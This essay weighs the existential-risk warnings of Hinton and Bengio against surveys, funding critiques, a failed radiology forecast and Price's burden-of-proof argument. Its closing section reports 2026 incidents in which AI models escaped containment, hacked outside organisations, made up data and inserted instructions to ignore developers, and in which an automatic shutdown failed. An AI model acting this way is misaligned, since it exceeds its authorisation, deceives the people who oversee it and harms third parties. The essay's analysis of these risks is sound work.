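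Their median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change was smaller than it sounds, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

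The study had no control group, and its authors were the speaker and the moderator. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, far less than the gap between this audience and the Harvard undergraduates. Soares is not one of the AI pioneers. If his talk did persuade newcomers, a speaker can do so without a Turing Award, but the study doesn't show whether Hinton would have persuaded more of them with the same words.

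To find that out, researchers would have to vary the speaker and hold the message constant. No published experiment seems to have done this with a pioneer's warning of existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar method, but it did not vary the speaker. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a randomly assigned packet of articles. Four packets varied the technology (language models or recommendation systems) and whether the text described it in human terms. A fifth, called "Doomsday", collected articles about severe risks to society. In research on the environmental effects of AI, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but the scientist was anonymous, so the result is weak evidence about the influence of a Nobel laureate.

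A proper test would randomly assign people to read the same warning attributed to Hinton, an unknown professor, the head of an AI company or nobody, while another group read something unrelated. Half of the Hinton group could also be told about his Nobel Prize. Researchers would ask about support for particular policies as well as general worry, and repeat the questions some weeks later. They should also test statements on different subjects. If Hinton's name raised agreement about liability law as much as about neural networks, that would be direct evidence for Goodell's view that a scientist's reputation carries beyond their field. Another group could read LeCun's reply as well as Hinton's warning, since people outside an experiment seldom hear from only one of the "godfathers" of AI.

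### Official roles

Politicians give both men a hearing, but Hinton has no official post, and Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" two days before Hinton's Senate briefing in September 2026. Bengio has been much more active inside official institutions. The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, commissioned the report series he chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser for it.

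Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. If a minister acts on the report, some of the credit belongs to the other experts and to the evidence they reviewed.

Bengio has a second such post at the UN. The General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and according to the United Nations, its members elected him and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026. The panel's first thematic brief came out on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its conclusion that stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not assure that more capable ones could be controlled. The brief did not predict a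 severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty about one as reassuring.

Two days later, Bengio went much further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they release it. He asked for licences like those governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, compulsory liability insurance, and a shared system for reporting incidents. He also pictured his children and grandson in a car speeding blindly into fog. In Goodell's terms, the speech was both inside and outside activity.

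### The Secretary-General's call

On 23 November, two months after that speech, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he told reporters at a summit in Barbados that countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Bengio had asked for much the same. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, the same three examples Bengio had used, had earned trust because their makers were accountable.

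Bengio probably did not persuade Guterres, who had held these views for years. Global Issues' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reports that he argued for global oversight at Bletchley Park. In July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he complained of an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". The best evidence that Bengio did not persuade him is Bengio's own speech to the Council, which shows that Guterres spoke first, at least on that occasion. Bengio said he was encouraged by what the Secretary-General and many national leaders had said that week about controlling the most advanced AI.

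Other people were pushing in the same direction. Linford's news digest *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (2026) reports that twenty countries and the European Union asked for a UN watchdog that week. Linford's *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for global rules too. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people who may never have heard of Bengio. Comparisons of AI with aviation and medicine are also common enough that two speakers could easily make them independently.

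The rise of generative AI may have influenced both Guterres and Bengio. Guterres recalled in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’* that he set up his first advisory body on AI in 2023, as generative AI "exploded in popularity". ChatGPT's release prompted Bengio's change of mind. When one event prompts both a scientist's warning and an official's proposal, the proposal will often come after the warning even if the official never heard it.

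None of this rules out influence. Bengio has been giving governments evidence for years, and Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the scientific panel's work to build cooperation. But a good test would look for ideas more distinctively Bengio's. Almost everyone in the debate had asked for independent oversight, so licensing and compulsory insurance are better candidates. Xinhua's account of the Barbados call mentions neither licensing nor insurance. If they appear in a draft framework, minutes and interviews with the officials who wrote it could show where they came from.

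The same arguments have also failed to persuade the US government, the one that matters most to the leading companies. Linford reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. That month Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

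### Public money for LawZero

Governments have supported Bengio most clearly by funding his work. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million) on 16 September 2026 and are splitting the cost.

The order of events is more useful here because it can rule out a cause, even where it can't establish one. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a February declaration in which the two countries named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The attack on Hugging Face came after that declaration, and the award followed two months after the attack. The attack may have affected the size or timing of the award, but it can't have started the talks.

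The declaration also shows that the two governments had a motive other than fear of extinction, which was to build up their own AI capacity and depend less on foreign technology. A Montreal laboratory under a Turing Award winner suited that aim. Bengio's scientific reputation might have been enough to win the money even if he had never given an interview. Canada had committed more than a billion dollars to AI before he began warning about it, when he was one of the technology's most quoted advocates. The grant pays for research into safer systems but does not require OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to change theirs.

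## How much weight a pioneer's warning should carry

Few people can check a forecast about superintelligence, so most have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. Philosophers say a person has epistemic authority on a question when what they know gives others reason to believe them. Hinton and Bengio plainly have it on neural networks, but it is less clear that they have it on human extinction, which also depends on what companies, governments and future machines will do.

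### The case for and against deference

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 blog post, describes a friend of the writer who doubted the risk from AI until he heard Hinton's warnings that May. The writer wonders whether the friend was right to change his mind so sharply because of one person's warnings.

There are good reasons to listen to Hinton. He, Bengio and LeCun have each worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years. Some others have too, but these three also have an unusual record of being right, since they backed the approach when most AI researchers were writing programs that followed explicit logical rules.

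Hinton and Bengio are also warning about the dangers of their own life's work. This is good evidence that they mean what they say, but sincere people are often wrong.

A stronger reason is that part of Hinton's worry came out of his own research. In 2022 he was developing a training method closer to how the brain might learn. According to the post, he later said he became concerned when he realised that backpropagation would outperform any method inspired by the brain. Few people are better placed to judge that. But concluding that AI threatens extinction takes further assumptions about what goals machines will have and whether people will be able to stop them, and Hinton has no comparable record on those questions.

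The post also gives reasons for caution. The pioneers chose neural networks because they resembled the brain, but the networks probably succeeded more because of the rich way they represent data, which would mean the three were right partly by luck. A commenter replied that the brain was worth imitating because it is so capable, which seems fair. The three had also published only one major paper between them in the previous five years, and like nearly everyone else, they failed to foresee how fast AI would advance. The writer concludes that they deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any individual expert deserves less weight on AI than in most fields, because nobody can forecast AI as well as physicists could forecast the power of an atomic bomb.

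That conclusion holds up well, although one of the objections has weakened. In 2023 it was reasonable to complain that other people were building the leading models, but some of those people now give warnings much like Hinton's. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown.

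LeCun makes it harder to defer to the pioneers. He has the same prize and much the same experience, and was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, but he puts the risk at close to zero, so credentials can't show who is right. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that with estimates this far apart, at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

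### The radiology forecast

Hinton's best-known forecast about AI's effect on society was wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody there objected.

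The ten years have now passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists are in short supply, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Besides reading scans, they consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also added to the work by making scans cheaper and faster, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

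Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he admits he was too quick, but thinks he was right about the direction, since AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. Gans also separates the prediction from the advice. How well a network can read a scan is a question about deep learning, while the number of radiologists a country should train depends on insurance rules, liability and an ageing population, none of which Hinton had studied. The staffing figures show the advice was bad, but they don't show whether AI now reads scans better than people.

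Bad advice from a famous scientist can do harm. Eight years after the forecast, a doctor in training wrote in The New Republic of knowing at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Nobody seems to have measured how much this added to the shortage.

Hinton's predictions have been wrong in both directions. He expected AI to replace radiologists too soon, but he and Bengio were both surprised by how capable language models had become by 2023. This is a reason to put wide margins around anything either of them predicts, rather than simply lowering their estimates. The radiology forecast does count against Hinton's confidence about social consequences. His warnings about extinction are more careful in this respect, because he puts the chance at 10% to 20%, whereas he called the radiology outcome "completely obvious".

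### What other researchers think

Surveys can show whether Hinton and Bengio are typical of their field. A 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, and Kestin and Soares took their main question from it. The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Hinton is therefore more worried than the typical researcher, but far from alone. However, these answers are three years old and predate most of the AI agents now in use.

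Field (2025) looked for the reasons behind such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and collected 111 responses. About two thirds were from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

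| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must think both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them anyway. That position is sensible, but it tends to get lost in a debate between Hinton and LeCun.

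Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. People who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

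Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the fellowship in which Field did the study, could account for some of that correlation. Belief in the danger may also lead to familiarity, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

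In a small experiment within the survey, Field gave respondents one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then repeated the questions. Opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a small intervention, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one would expect somewhat more change. The low response rate also calls for caution, since people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

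Even so, Field's results make it harder to treat skill at building AI as expertise in its dangers. Most of these respondents knew machine learning well and safety research poorly. On this view, Bengio's warnings deserve more weight now than in 2020, because he has since spent years on the subject and chaired an international review of the evidence. But giving the most weight to those who have studied the danger longest also favours people who were worried enough to start studying it.

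### Why people signed

People sign open letters for different reasons, so a long list of signatures doesn't reliably solve this problem. In spring 2023 two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter that called for a six-month pause. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) draws on 37 responses, 21 of them from people the students spoke to. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory admitted not having read the whole letter.

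The signatories who replied had signed because they wanted companies to slow down, or regulators and the public to pay attention. Many were worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power. This was a course paper with a small, self-selected sample, so the proportions may not hold for the other signatories. But it does show that not everyone who signed the pause letter did so out of concern about existential risk. The one-sentence statement that followed in May is better evidence of that concern, because it was entirely about extinction.

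Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the pause letter but refused to sign the extinction statement. He told Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, that he had signed the letter because of job losses and the use of people's data without consent. The invitation to sign the extinction statement had the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic). Some people who accepted such invitations were presumably deferring to Hinton and Bengio. To that extent, a reader who treats the other signatures as independent support for Hinton and Bengio is counting the two men's opinion twice.

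### Present harms

Mitchell's complaint that Hinton passed over discrimination and abuse is part of a wider objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues describe Gebru's stronger view that the warnings are a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies, and that those who switch from praising AI to warning about it lack credibility. Hinton did switch, and he has invested in Cohere, but he also gave up his position at Google to speak.

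Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments to test whether stories about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms, and published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people exposed to these stories became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

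This is fairly good evidence against the version of the objection in which each person has a fixed stock of worry. It can't settle whether the warnings crowd out other subjects in the press and in legislatures, which matters more for policy. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but an editor has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. To test this, researchers would have to track articles, hearings, bills and grants over time.

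Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence on the distraction argument. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. One state's record in one year doesn't settle much, but it is some evidence against the argument.

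Mitchell's other complaint, about Hinton's silence over Gebru, does not depend on what these studies find. It concerns how he used his position, and it would hold even if his warnings were correct and distracted nobody.

### The money behind the letters

Brownell's article in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, described the open letters as part of a coordinated, well-funded campaign. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. The institute replied that it had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he was not affiliated with the institute or the center.

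Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), told Brownell that he had refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He had read several of the leading books on the dangers of AI. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said, adding that people were using every means they had to generate fear.

Money affects who gets heard. It pays for staff to write statements, collect famous names and call reporters, and it can help put people who share the donor's concerns into government offices. It can also change what experts work on. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told Brownell that the abundant funding had probably influenced some junior researchers. If so, the grants partly explain how many researchers are worried, which makes their number weaker evidence of risk.

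Who pays to publicize a warning doesn't affect the danger itself, such as whether an AI system would resist being switched off. If Sutton is right that the warnings lack an argument, that is a reason to reject them. His complaint about the campaign is a reason to check them more carefully, and also to ask who is funding the reassurances.

### Price's low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the two sides of this debate do not carry the same burden of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent person.

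Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI, he suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

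By that standard, almost any published estimate is alarming. If the median researcher in the 2023 survey overstated the risk a thousandfold, the true figure would be one in 20,000, still 500 times Price's limit. A reader who accepts this reasoning needs only to doubt that LeCun could be certain to one part in ten million, and doesn't have to trust Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% or decide between the two men.

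The principle is vulnerable to an old objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can demand action by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price grants that the objection is reasonable and gives two replies. In practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. But both replies bring back the question of expertise, which the principle seemed to avoid. The probabilities are opinions, and they are worth taking seriously only if the people who hold them know something about the subject.

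The principle is also more useful for deciding whether to investigate a danger than for deciding what to do about it. Investigating a remote danger requires little sacrifice compared with banning a technology, and a ban might create dangers of its own, as people who fear losing a race with China argue. Price mainly asks influential people to stop dismissing the risk, and his argument is convincing for that modest purpose. Justifying the ban on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio called for in 2025 would take much more.

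### The incidents of 2026

The warnings can now be partly checked against events. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. The models got past their isolation controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

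Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that one OpenAI model had searched public code for exposed passwords to data services, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Another had added instructions to ignore developers' messages to summaries of its own work. Anthropic has admitted that its agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

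The clearest case began on 20 September, when OpenAI was training a research model on a search task using only a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the internet filtering and used it to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI said it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and in November published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which puts containment during research first among its layers of defence.

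Hinton and Bengio have long said that AI systems could get around the limits people set for them, and that companies might not be able to prevent it. These incidents support both claims, whatever one thinks of the two men. The incidents also count against Gomez's 2023 complaint that the fears were detached from what the systems could do, at least for hacking and evading controls.

The incidents provide much less evidence about extinction. As far as the reports show, the models were trying to finish tasks people had given them, but by unauthorized means. That is some evidence for instrumental convergence, since access to data and the internet is useful for almost any task. But none of these reports describes a model trying to keep itself running for good or to take power from people. We also can't estimate the probability of catastrophe from the incidents, because companies don't publish how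 many runs went as planned.

Many security experts also said that basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI attributed them to both inadequate security and models improving faster than it had expected. If the experts are right, better engineering could remove much of the present danger. Hinton and Bengio's larger fear is that the same engineering would fail against a far more capable system, and no incident so far has tested that.

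The September case could lend some support to the 35% of Field's respondents who thought we can always turn AI off, since someone eventually stopped the run by hand. But it took more than two and a half hours, and the model was only trying to answer a research question.
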